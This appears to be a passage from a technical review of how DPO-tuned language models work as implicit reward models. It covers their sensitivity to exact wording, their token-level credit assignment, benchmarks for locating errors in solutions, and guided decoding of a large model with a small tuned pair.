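Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this argument fails. Suppose tuning multiplies the reference model's probability for each correct answer to a prompt by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every wrong one, but the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta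 = 0.02$, this factor is 7.4. If the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts, the tuned model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still answer correctly fewer than eight times in a million.

Razin and colleagues tested whether implicit reward models can judge responses they can't generate. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are generally hard to find but easy to check. Each prompt described a network of ten points with at least one such route, and the chosen response was a valid route while the rejected one was invalid. After training on 1,000 pairs, implicit models based on the small language model Pythia-1B ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for explicit models. When the implicit models had to write one route for each training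 and test network, none of the routes was valid.

A random ordering of ten points follows a given cycle only about once in 181,000 attempts, and the models made one attempt for each of 1,200 networks. They may therefore have improved somewhat at finding routes even though they never succeeded. The experiment covers only one artificial task, but it refutes the claim that an implicit model must learn to generate correct answers to recognize them.

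The result also helps explain why the DPO-tuned model in Yuan and colleagues' experiments was the best scorer and the worst problem solver, because good ranking does not require much skill at solving problems. But it does not explain why tuning made the model worse at solving them. That decline still suggests that wrong answers the reference model rarely writes get high scores.

### Why the exact words matter

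Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how each type of model learns from a single preference pair. A language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers. An explicit reward model scores a response by multiplying the representation of the whole response by a list of learned weights. A language model instead uses the representation of the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, with a separate list of weights for each token.

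To keep the analysis simple, they assume that training changes only these weights and leaves the representations fixed. Take one training step on a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, and ask how the score of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ changes. For an explicit model, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(x',y')=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h(x',y'),\;h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big\rangle.$$

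Here $h$ is the hidden representation, $\eta$ is the size of the training step, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a larger number when the lists point in similar directions. The score of $y'$ therefore rises if its representation is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one, whether or not the responses share any words.

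For an implicit model, the change depends on every pairing of a token in $y'$ with a token in the training responses. Up to terms of order $\eta^2$,

$$\Delta \hat r(x',y')=\eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_c)\,\big\langle h'_k,h^c_l\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_r)\,\big\langle h'_k,h^r_l\big\rangle\Big],$$

where $h'_k$ is the representation of the text before token $k$ of $y'$, and $h^c_l$ and $h^r_l$ are the same for token $l$ of the chosen and rejected responses. The coefficient $\rho$ is where the exact words come in. Write $p$ for the model's next-token probabilities at position $k$ of $y'$, and $q$ for those at position $l$ of a training response $y$. Then

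$$\rho_{kl}(y)=\mathbb{1}[y'_k=y_l]-q(y'_k)-p(y_l)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v).$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. When they are the same, $\rho$ is positive, and similarity to the chosen response raises the score, as in an explicit model. When they differ, $\rho$ can be negative, in which case similarity lowers the score. Razin and colleagues expect this especially when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, which is often true of synonyms.

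For example, suppose that after some prompt the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.2, "no" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1. A training pair has "yes" as the chosen response and "no" as the rejected one. The coefficient for the chosen response is 0.34 for "yes" but −0.36 for "certainly". Subtracting the coefficients for the rejected response gives totals of 0.70 for "yes" and −0.30 for "certainly", so the training step lowers the score of a word that means the same as the chosen one. The total for "nope" is also −0.30, so the step does not separate "certainly" from "nope".

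As with "good" and "the" in the earlier example, one wording gains probability at the expense of others, whatever they mean.

### A theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues generalize the example in a theorem. It assumes that the representations are fixed, every training response is one token long, both types of model can fit the training data perfectly, and the training steps are small enough. Under these assumptions, the implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 50% throughout training on pairs of single tokens that never appeared as training responses. On the same pairs, the explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least those that an ideal linear separator of the training representations would rank correctly.

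In the proof for the implicit model, the preference loss depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the sum that normalizes the probabilities cancels. Each training pair then changes only the weights of its own two tokens. Unseen tokens keep their weights from the reference model, so the relative probabilities of any two unseen tokens don't change. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, and a tie counts as half a success.

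The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. In real training the representations change too, which can move the probabilities of tokens that never appeared in the data. Real responses are also long and share most of their vocabulary with the training data, so the theorem does not imply that implicit models will fail on ordinary text. The guarantee for explicit models also requires representations that separate good answers from bad ones. Without them, an explicit model can do no better than chance.

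### Eight sentences and their paraphrases

Razin and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in an experiment with real language models. They trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement with statements from the Persona dataset over disagreement. For training, they wrote four sentences expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". They then tested the models on new sentences with the same meanings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

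Both types of model ranked the original sentences perfectly, including on new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. The result held for four language models, three random seeds, and a range of learning rates and values of β.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, and the choice of sentences probably explains much of it. Two of the four rejected training sentences begin with "My", and so do both of the good paraphrases, the new sentences that express agreement. Training made "My" less likely as an opening word, so the good paraphrases are penalized on their first word. The bad ones begin with "I", which opens none of the training sentences. Because there are only two new sentences of each kind, this coincidence biases every test pair in the same direction, and other paraphrases might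 have given a very different figure. The experiment is still good evidence for the mechanism, because the opening word would not have affected a model that scored sentences by meaning.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit versions of each on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, in a separate experiment, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of mathematics solutions. To test the effect of wording, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite both responses in each UltraFeedback test pair with as few of the original words as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the meaning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

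| Test set | Explicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Implicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Explicit, trained on RewardMATH | Implicit, trained on RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
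| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models were more accurate on every version of the UltraFeedback test, but the implicit models did not lose more accuracy when the wording changed. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by between 6 and 7 points for both types, and translation lowered it more for the explicit models. The implicit models were already about 11 points behind on the original test. Razin and colleagues attribute this gap to the implicit models' sensitivity to wording too, because unseen answers to similar prompts are also worded differently. That is plausible, but the paraphrase results don't confirm it.

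The size of that initial gap may also depend on the amount of data. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and their explicit models led by less than 2 points on the same kind of test. If an implicit model has to learn each wording separately, more data should help it more than it helps an explicit one. The two groups also used different language models and settings, so the comparison can only suggest that the amount of data matters.

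The clearest evidence of a problem with wording comes from the models trained on RewardMATH. The explicit and implicit models both scored about 97% on new pairs from that collection. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, which covers the same subject but uses solutions from another source, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

The results were different when the subject changed. After training on chat, the implicit models led by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and by 8 on code, and the two types tied on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, the implicit models led by 14 points on code. Both types scored below 50% on the chat tests, so their similar results there are weak evidence of which is more robust.

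Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit models did better on these tests. Better mathematical judgement seems an unlikely reason, since the implicit models scored much higher on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat (73.7%) than after training on mathematics (51.5%). Lin and colleagues found the explicit model ahead, at 83.0% to 71.7%, when they trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which also cover mathematics and code. The implicit models' lead may therefore depend on the small training set or on the choice of language model.

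Further tests narrowed down the cause of the gap. An explicit model reads only the representation at the end of the response, whereas an implicit score also uses those in the middle, which might mislead it. But when Razin and colleagues trained an explicit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the average of all the representations, the pattern stayed the same. It also stayed the same for an implicit version with no reference model. (This does not contradict the RewardBench result, where the reference model was the wrong one.)

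Another model scores a response by the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the response is correct. Trained on RewardMATH, it reached 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics. Its scores are also token probabilities, but always for the same token. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own words, rather than from using token probabilities at all.

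### Mixed results from other benchmarks

Sensitivity to exact words could help when a single word makes an answer wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests many such cases. In one, an answer about Schrödinger's cat is correct if it says "superposition" and wrong if it says "entanglement". An explicit reward model gave the two versions 4.48 and 4.47, and gave a longer wrong version 4.66. For most subjects, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers, so a scorer could not succeed by recognizing the better model's writing. DPO models did better on this benchmark than comparable explicit reward models.

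In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested almost the opposite skill, choosing the answer whose style best fits the prompt. They took four answers to the same question in different styles, such as terse and formal or chatty and long, and wrote a prompt for each answer that made it the best fit. An explicit model from the Tülu 3 family picked the better of two answers 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a DPO model with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone. When picking the best of four, where guessing gives 25%, the explicit model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%.

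Length may contribute to the DPO model's poor result, because the implicit reward of text from other models tends to fall as the text gets longer. In this benchmark, the most verbose answers average about twice as many tokens as the tersest. Neither benchmark controlled its models' training as closely as Lin and colleagues or Razin and colleagues did, but the two benchmarks' results together suggest that which type of scorer works better depends on how the candidates differ.

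### What carries over to search

Almost all the candidates in a search contain wordings that no preference pair included, so the search depends on how well the scores generalize. Razin and colleagues' formula also applies to unfinished text, where the change in a prefix's score is the same double sum but stops at the prefix's last token. Training on one pair can therefore lower the score of a half-written answer that starts with the same good content as the chosen response but words it differently.

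A search loses little by dropping one of two equivalent phrasings. Suppose two partial solutions begin "First add the two sides" and "Start by summing both sides", and the reference model is equally likely to finish either correctly. Their exact soft values are the same, so the search can drop either without harm. But it may discard a better solution if a poor idea in familiar wording outscores a good idea in unfamiliar wording. This is likely when differences in wording change the scores more than differences in value do.

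These experiments do not show how often this happens in practice, because they all test rankings of complete responses, and a model that ranks finished answers well can still rank half-finished ones badly. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* lists several methods that nevertheless turn a score learned from whole responses into token-level rewards. Researchers need labels for individual steps to measure how accurately a model scores them, including after a change of format.

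The tests of wording also compare different pairs than a search does. In the UltraFeedback tests, GPT-4.1 rewrote both responses, so any penalty for unfamiliar words affected both. A search can compare a familiar wording with an unfamiliar one, where any penalty affects only the unfamiliar one. But the candidates in a search usually come from one model answering one prompt, and their wording probably varies less than that of paraphrases designed to share as few words as possible. The test most like a search is Lin and colleagues' test with new answers to UltraFeedback prompts, in which the implicit model did worse than the explicit one.

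The results also don't show that an explicit reward model would guide a search better. Developers usually train explicit models on complete responses too, and nothing makes such a model's score for a prefix consistent with its scores for the possible endings. An implicit model has that consistency by construction, even when its scores for the endings are wrong.

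## Whether the scores find the tokens and steps that matter

A scorer can pick the better of two complete responses without crediting the right words. The earliest evidence that DPO scores do credit the right words comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who used their 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model to score a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview. In the summary, the poster has named a salary expectation of 38k to 45k, has an offer of 38k for an entry-level position, and asks whether to negotiate. The researchers then changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position. Both changes stood out in the token log-ratios, while the log-ratios of the other words hardly moved.

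The change to the management position is more informative than the change to the salary offer. The two versions are identical up to the salary offer, so the scores there compare two possible next tokens at the same point in the text, which is the comparison log-ratios suit best. The word "management" comes after the text has already gone wrong, and a score that only reflected the first error would have changed for every later word too. Rafailov and colleagues see this as a promising sign that DPO models can combine what they learned from separate examples. But both errors are obvious, and the researchers knew where to look because they had planted them. They call the evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies.

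### Choosing among complete solutions

Yuan and colleagues' DPO-tuned scorer was 50.4% accurate at choosing solutions, compared with 47.8% for their version of Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd samples several continuations from each step, labels the step by how they turn out, and trains a scorer on the labels. Their version used the same problems and solutions as the cross-entropy version of the implicit scorer but about 39 times as much computation, and it was still slightly less accurate. The DPO scorer led Math-Shepherd by about 4 points on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had also written the training solutions, by 2.8 points on those by Llama-3.1-70B, and by 1 point on those by Mistral-7B.

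Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second round of training did not help. Accuracy averaged 50.1% across the nine combinations of solution-generating model and number of candidates. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a strong process reward model can be trained without step labels, but caution that the labels they used were noisy and that a better training method might make use of them.

The test rates each solution by its lowest-scoring step, but it checks only whether correct solutions score higher than wrong ones. Suppose a correct solution has step scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, and another solution makes its error in the second step and has scores of 0.01, 0.02 and −0.04. The rule picks the correct solution, even though the wrong solution's lowest score falls on the third step and its error scores higher than the sound first step.

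### Locating the first wrong step

ProcessBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests error location directly. Given a step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem, a scorer must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step, and the share of error-free solutions it accepts. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two, so a scorer that accepts 90% of the error-free solutions but locates the error in only 17% of the flawed ones gets an F1 of 29.

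*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* compared five scorers on four small language models. The study first fine-tuned each model on solutions tagged with moves such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY. It then sampled five solutions to each problem and, when some were right and others wrong, kept one of each to train the scorers. Q-RM is an explicit scorer that rates single tokens. EndoRM takes token rewards directly from the fine-tuned model, without any training on right and wrong answers. The prefix-trained model also uses log-ratios, but fits them to the final outcome at every prefix. Each cell below gives best-of-N accuracy in per cent, averaged over two mathematics benchmarks, followed by the ProcessBench F1.

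| Scorer | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.3 / 27.8 | 46.7 / 42.4 | 7.7 / 27.5 | 19.9 / 31.9 |
| Implicit process reward model | 25.1 / 25.4 | 46.7 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 27.9 | 20.3 / 30.0 |
| Q-RM | 27.1 / 38.2 | 47.3 / 45.3 | 8.3 / 27.3 | 19.7 / 37.7 |
| EndoRM | 21.2 / 30.6 | 40.5 / 30.8 | 6.0 / 30.2 | 15.9 / 28.8 |
| Prefix-trained model | 28.1 / 39.1 | 46.8 / 45.6 | 8.6 / 34.0 | 20.7 / 38.3 |

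On Qwen3-0.6B, the DPO scorer is within 2 points of the best at choosing solutions but 11 points behind at finding errors. On Qwen3-8B, it is only about 3 points behind at finding errors. It trails the prefix-trained model by about 5 points on both GSM8K's school problems and Omni-MATH's much harder ones. On the ProcessBench problems drawn from the MATH dataset, it scores 48.2, ahead of the prefix-trained model's 47.8 and Q-RM's 45.2.

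Model size doesn't fully explain the pattern. Q-RM leads the DPO scorer by about 6 points on Llama-3.2-3B but has no lead on Llama-3.2-1B, so an explicit scorer is not always better at finding errors. The prefix-trained scorer has the highest average on all four models. The least favorable comparison for the DPO scorer is with EndoRM, which is the worst at choosing solutions on every model but, on the two smallest, finds errors better than the scorers trained with DPO or on outcome labels.

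The F1 also depends on which log-ratios the tester uses to judge a step. Earlier tests, following Yuan and colleagues, added up the log-ratios from the start of the response to the end of the step. The results in the table use only the step's own tokens. On Qwen3-0.6B, this change raised F1 from 23.2 to 27.8 for the DPO scorer, from 23.8 to 25.4 for the implicit process reward model and from 32.1 to 39.1 for the prefix-trained model.

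One theoretical reason for the improvement is that the missing prompt constant, which makes fixed cut-offs unreliable for prefix scores, cancels from the score of a single step. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of solving a problem. A good idea raises the chance to 50%, and then an error cuts it to 2%. At β = 0.05, the ideal score is −0.16 for the erroneous step alone, but 0.03 for the prefix that ends with it, because the chance is still above its starting level. A tester who counts negative scores as errors would catch this one only with the step score.

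### How a good ranker can misplace the credit

Noise matters less when many token scores are added up. Suppose each token of a right solution scores 0.01 higher on average than its counterpart in a wrong one, and the difference has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The right solution's token then scores higher in only 58% of single-token comparisons. Over 200 tokens, the average difference adds up to 2, while the noise's standard deviation grows only to 0.71, so the right solution has the higher total more than 99% of the time. Such a scorer would be excellent for choosing among complete solutions, as in best-of-N, but nearly useless for judging single tokens.

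Measurements in *Se-DPO* suggest that real scores have noise of this kind. Its researchers tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples and followed the token scores in 200 others through 15 checkpoints. The noise in neighbouring tokens was almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.05. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest scores early in training were still in that group late in training. (They used the top fifth by size, ignoring the sign, so two unrelated rankings would share about 20%.)

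Scores were least stable for tokens at points where the reference model's next-token predictions were uncertain. The rank correlation between the entropy of those predictions and the variance of the score over the second half of training was 0.86. This is a problem for search, which needs guidance when choosing between several plausible tokens. The correlation was weaker among tokens with large scores, so a large score at an uncertain point is not necessarily noise.

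*Se-DPO* also cites earlier work in which punctuation and line breaks received disproportionately large scores, and suggests that this is a feature of early training because the ranking of tokens stabilizes later. That doesn't follow, since the ranking is bound to get closer to the final checkpoint's ranking as training nears its end, whether or not the final ranking puts punctuation on top.

The same paper offers an indirect test by using the size of the scores, together with the entropy, to weight each token in the DPO loss. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6%, which would make sense if large scores marked important tokens. But the average rating on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Changing the weights also changes how much and how fast training alters the model, so an improvement is weak evidence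 that the weighting favored the right tokens.

Finding errors and choosing the best of N answers also require accuracy at different points in a response. When *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* trained a variant of the prefix-trained Qwen3-0.6B model with more weight on early prefixes, F1 for finding errors rose from 39.1 to 40.1, but best-of-N accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 45.2% to 43.1%. Putting more weight on late prefixes instead lowered F1 to 37.2 and raised best-of-N accuracy to 46.5%. The data and the form of the score were the same for all three models, so best-of-N accuracy doesn't reliably show which model finds errors better, even when the models are closely related.

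The text also differs between the two tests. The best-of-N candidates came from the same fine-tuned models that wrote the training solutions, with the same tags, while ProcessBench's solutions have another format. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* attributes much of the poor error location to this shift, which fits the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found in complete responses. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the rewards also misplace credit on familiar text. Testing that would require step labels for solutions in the training format.

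### Correct steps and promising steps

ProcessBench tests judgments of whether a step is correct, whereas a value is the chance that the solution succeeds. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) insist on this difference and object to labelling steps by sampled continuations, because such labels depend on what comes after the step rather than on the step itself.

For example, a model might drop a minus sign but repair the mistake six times in ten when it checks its work, so the value after the wrong step is 0.6. Another step might be a valid substitution that leads to messy algebra and cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2. Judging these steps by their exact values would make the substitution look worse than it is and might miss the dropped sign. Jia and colleagues also label every prefix that contains an error as wrong, whereas the value can recover after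 an error.

F1 therefore can't prove whether value estimates are good or poor. How much locating errors differs from estimating values depends on which model completes the text. If that model is weak and rarely repairs its mistakes, a first error usually ruins the solution, so exact values should locate most errors. The models in the table are small enough that their low scores probably reflect poor value estimates to some extent, but determining how much requires continuations.

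Jia and colleagues also criticize scorers that add up step scores because every step then gets equal credit. The steps do get equal weight in the loss, but their scores can still be very unequal. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained an explicit scorer to judge each solution by its worst prefix, using only final outcomes as labels. The scorer soon gave meaningful ratings only to complete solutions and a trivial rating to every earlier prefix. The complete solution contains all the information needed to predict its own label, so training did not require the scorer to rate earlier prefixes accurately. Many token allocations can fit one preference dataset for the same reason, and this experiment shows that the problem also affects a scorer that doesn't use log-ratios.

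### Testing tokens with continuations

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* tested its prefix-trained model against actual continuations. The researchers cut solutions to 500 competition problems at random points and took the five most probable next tokens at each cut. The fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B model then completed the solution once from each token, which gave 2,500 branches. The prefix value predicted branch success with an AUC of 0.64. The change in value from the new token alone had a correlation of only 0.0226 with success.

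The AUC is modest, and part of it may come from differences between problems. If the value is higher on easy problems than on hard ones, it will predict success across the whole set even if it doesn't distinguish between partial solutions to the same problem. Calculating the AUC within each problem would remove this effect.

The correlation looks damning but says little, because a single continuation is a very noisy measure of a token's worth. Suppose a score equals a token's true advantage $A$ exactly, and let $U$ be 1 if the one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the size and sign of $A$ are unrelated to how promising the position already was, the covariance of $A$ and $U$ is just the variance of $A$, so

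$$\mathrm{Corr}(A,U)=\frac{\mathrm{sd}(A)}{\mathrm{sd}(U)}.$$

The fine-tuned model solves about a third of these problems, so the standard deviation of $U$ is about 0.47. If a typical token changes the chance of success by one percentage point, a perfect score would therefore have a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcomes. With 2,500 branches, the sampling error of the correlation is also about 0.02, or more if branches from the same position resemble each other. The data are therefore compatible with a worthless score, and also with a perfect one if typical tokens change the chance of success by less than about 3 percentage points.

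More continuations per token would distinguish these cases. The next table gives the correlation a perfect score would have with the measured success rates, assuming the average chance of success is one third at every position.

| Typical effect of a token on success | 1 continuation | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 5 points | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
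| 20 points | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The prefix-trained model fits the average log-ratio per token up to each point. If a token leaves a solution's prospects unchanged, its advantage should be zero, but its score must equal the average so far to keep that average steady. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* accordingly warns against reading the one-token change as a difference in probability, and calls it a local training signal. The choice of tokens matters too, because most of the 2,500 branches probably began with a token that the fine-tuned model would rarely write. In a separate measurement, that model gave an average of only 1.33 possible next tokens a probability of at least 10%. The test also doesn't directly measure DPO scores, since the researchers ran it only on their improved model.

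### A log-ratio that does rank tokens

In one case a log-ratio is certain to put the possible next tokens in the right order. Nguyen and colleagues start from all the ways a policy might continue from a state $s$ and divide them into those that succeed and those that fail. Let $f_+(v)$ be the share of the successes that continue with token $v$, and $f_-(v)$ the share of the failures that do. If $p$ is the chance of success at $s$ and $p_v$ the chance once $v$ is added, it follows from Bayes' rule that

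$$\log\frac{f_+(v)}{f_-(v)}=\log\frac{p_v}{1-p_v}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each term on the right is the logit of a probability. The last term is the same for every token, and a logit rises with its probability, so the token with the highest ratio has the best chance of success.

The ideal DPO ratio is closely related. With right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, it compares successes with all continuations instead of with failures, so it measures the change in the log of the chance of success rather than in its logit. Both measures rank the possible next tokens at a given point in the same order, but they space them differently. A rise in the chance of success from 50% to 90% adds 0.59 to the log and 2.20 to the logit, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds 0.10 to the log and 2.40 to the logit.

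Scores that rank tokens correctly can still be unreliable for training if the gaps between them are wrong. In an example by Nguyen and colleagues, three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 4. The order is right, so the scores can be used to pick the best token. But if training takes 0.2 of probability from the middle token and splits it equally between the other two, the average score rises by 0.2 while the average value stays the same.

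Nguyen and colleagues tested scores that come from hints shown to one model rather than from preference tuning. The model's token probabilities under different hints are not guaranteed to match the token probabilities among successes and failures. The researchers therefore propose three checks before treating such a score as credit for a token.

The score did not track success on competition mathematics, where its AUC was 0.505, close to chance. An external judge with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the necessary information was available, but the model's token probabilities did not reflect it. On the biology questions, the hint was the correct answer, so the tokens that state the final answer might account for much of the separation in scores. That separation therefore reveals little about the reasoning before those tokens.

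If a score can't separate right from wrong solutions, that is strong evidence that it doesn't rank tokens correctly either. Nguyen and colleagues go slightly too far in arguing that such a score can't be ranking them correctly. Suppose the value of a correct solution falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then rises to 1, while the value of a wrong one rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then falls to 0. If a scorer multiplies every advantage at the first position by ten, the correct solution totals −3.1 and the wrong one 3.1, but the scorer still ranks the possible tokens at each position perfectly.

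When a hint is a critique of the solution being scored, it may raise or lower the score simply because the two texts match. In the mathematics experiment, feedback on the same solution gave an AUC of 0.588. With feedback on a different solution to the same problem, the AUC was 0.512 for one kind of hint and 0.416 for another. A DPO scorer uses no hints, but testing it on responses from its own training pairs carries a similar risk.

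Between 57% and 71% of the total absolute token credit fell on the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. *Se-DPO* found DPO scores least stable at this kind of position. Training on final outcomes alone reached 64.2% on the mathematics test, while five ways of adding the token scores reached between 24.2% and 33.9%.

### What a decisive test needs

None of these experiments measures what a DPO model's score for a token should equal. To measure that, a tester would stop a response partway, take several plausible next tokens, and complete the text many times from each. The tester would then check whether the scores predict which token leads to better results. Because every token would follow the same partial response, the scores could not predict the results just by reflecting differences in difficulty, length or format between responses.

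The tester has to say which policy samples the continuations. To check the soft-value reading with right-or-wrong rewards, the tester should use the reference model, because exact soft values rank tokens by that model's success rate. With graded rewards, the tester should compare averages of $e^{R/\beta}$ instead of success rates, using the training β, expressed on the reward's scale. Someone who plans to let the tuned model finish the text, or to search from it, should sample continuations the same way and may get a different ranking of tokens.

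Random positions are a poor choice for a test, since most tokens barely change the chance of success. Cohen and colleagues looked for points where that chance changes sharply. A test could do the same, but it would need fresh continuations for the final measurement, so that it doesn't count differences between tokens that were due to luck. The tuned model's plain log-probabilities should serve as a baseline, since they matched the log-ratios at best-of-N.

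This test requires a lot of sampling but is feasible. Sampling 100 continuations for each of five tokens at 500 positions requires 250,000 completions. By the table above, a perfect score would then reach a correlation of 0.73 if tokens typically change the chance of success by 5 percentage points. Very hard problems need far more continuations. At β = 0.05, a token that raises the reference model's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1% should get the same score as one that raises it from 10% to 100%, but in the first case 100 continuations will usually contain no successes either before or after the token is added.

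## Steering another model with the scores

The scores can also guide a model other than the two they come from. To avoid tuning a much larger model, researchers tune a small one and use the log-ratios between its tuned and untuned versions to steer the larger model, whose parameters stay fixed.

### Borrowing the effect of tuning

The simplest kind of guided decoding changes the large model's probabilities at every token. The decoder multiplies the large model's probability for each possible next token by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small reference model's, then rescales the results to sum to one:

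$$\pi_{\mathrm{guided}}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{N(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{large}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Here $N(s)$ is the rescaling sum, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. At λ = 1, applying the formula to the small reference model gives exactly the small tuned model.

Suppose the large model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the small tuned model gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the small reference model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The ratios of tuned to reference probability are 0.5, 1.5 and 1. At λ = 1 the guided probabilities are 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12, so the second token becomes more likely than the first. At λ = 2 they are 0.16, 0.73 and 0.11.

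*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) calls this method emulated fine-tuning, or up-scaling when it combines a small tuned model with a large untuned one. Up-scaling recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factuality over the small tuned model alone. Proxy tuning, from 2024, uses the same idea.

Dividing by the reference model's probabilities can preserve the large model's knowledge. Suppose the large model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3 as the capital of Australia, while the small tuned model and the small reference model both give them 0.2 and 0.7. The ratio of tuned to reference probability is 1 for both cities, so Canberra stays more probable. Without the division, multiplying by the small tuned model's probabilities would favour Sydney, by 0.21 to 0.12.

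The method needs the large model's full next-token probabilities, and all three models must share a vocabulary. It also needs two extra model passes for every token.

### Whose continuations the scores describe

A perfectly trained small pair can still steer a large model towards the wrong token. The pair's prefix score measures soft value for the small reference model's continuations, but the large model will write the actual continuation.

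Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 1. The first token is either A, which begins an elegant method that the small model usually gets wrong, or B, which begins a laborious one.

| | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Small reference model's chance of success | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Soft value for the small model | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Large model's chance of success | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Soft value for the large model | 0.86 | 0.62 |

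If the small reference model picks A and B equally often, the ideal log-ratios are −0.20 for A and 0.17 for B. These are exactly right for the small model, but they wrongly steer the large model away from A. If the large model also starts from an even split, guidance at λ = 1 lowers its probability of choosing A to 41%, whereas ideal tuning of the large model would raise it to 56%.

The rescaling step shows where the two diverge. At λ = 1, the guided decoder writes a complete response $y$ with probability

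$$\pi_{\mathrm{guided}}(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y)\,\frac{e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{\prod_t N(s_t)},$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the small pair's implicit reward and the product runs over every point at which the decoder chose a token. Ideal tuning of the large model on that reward would have the same numerator but divide by one constant for the whole prompt. For the small reference model, every $N(s)$ is 1, so the two agree. For the large model, $N(s)$ is higher wherever the large model is likelier than the small one to do what the guide rewards. If the second token decides the outcome in the example, $N$ is 2.03 after A and 1.10 after B. The decoder therefore penalizes A for being a place where the large model does well.

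Later tokens can make up for much of this. In the same two-token case, guidance raises the large model's success rate to 92% after A and 73% after B, because neither model has anything left to generate after the last token. Overall, the guided model succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 65% without guidance and 83% after ideal tuning. Good results from guided decoding therefore don't prove that the guide ranks early tokens correctly.

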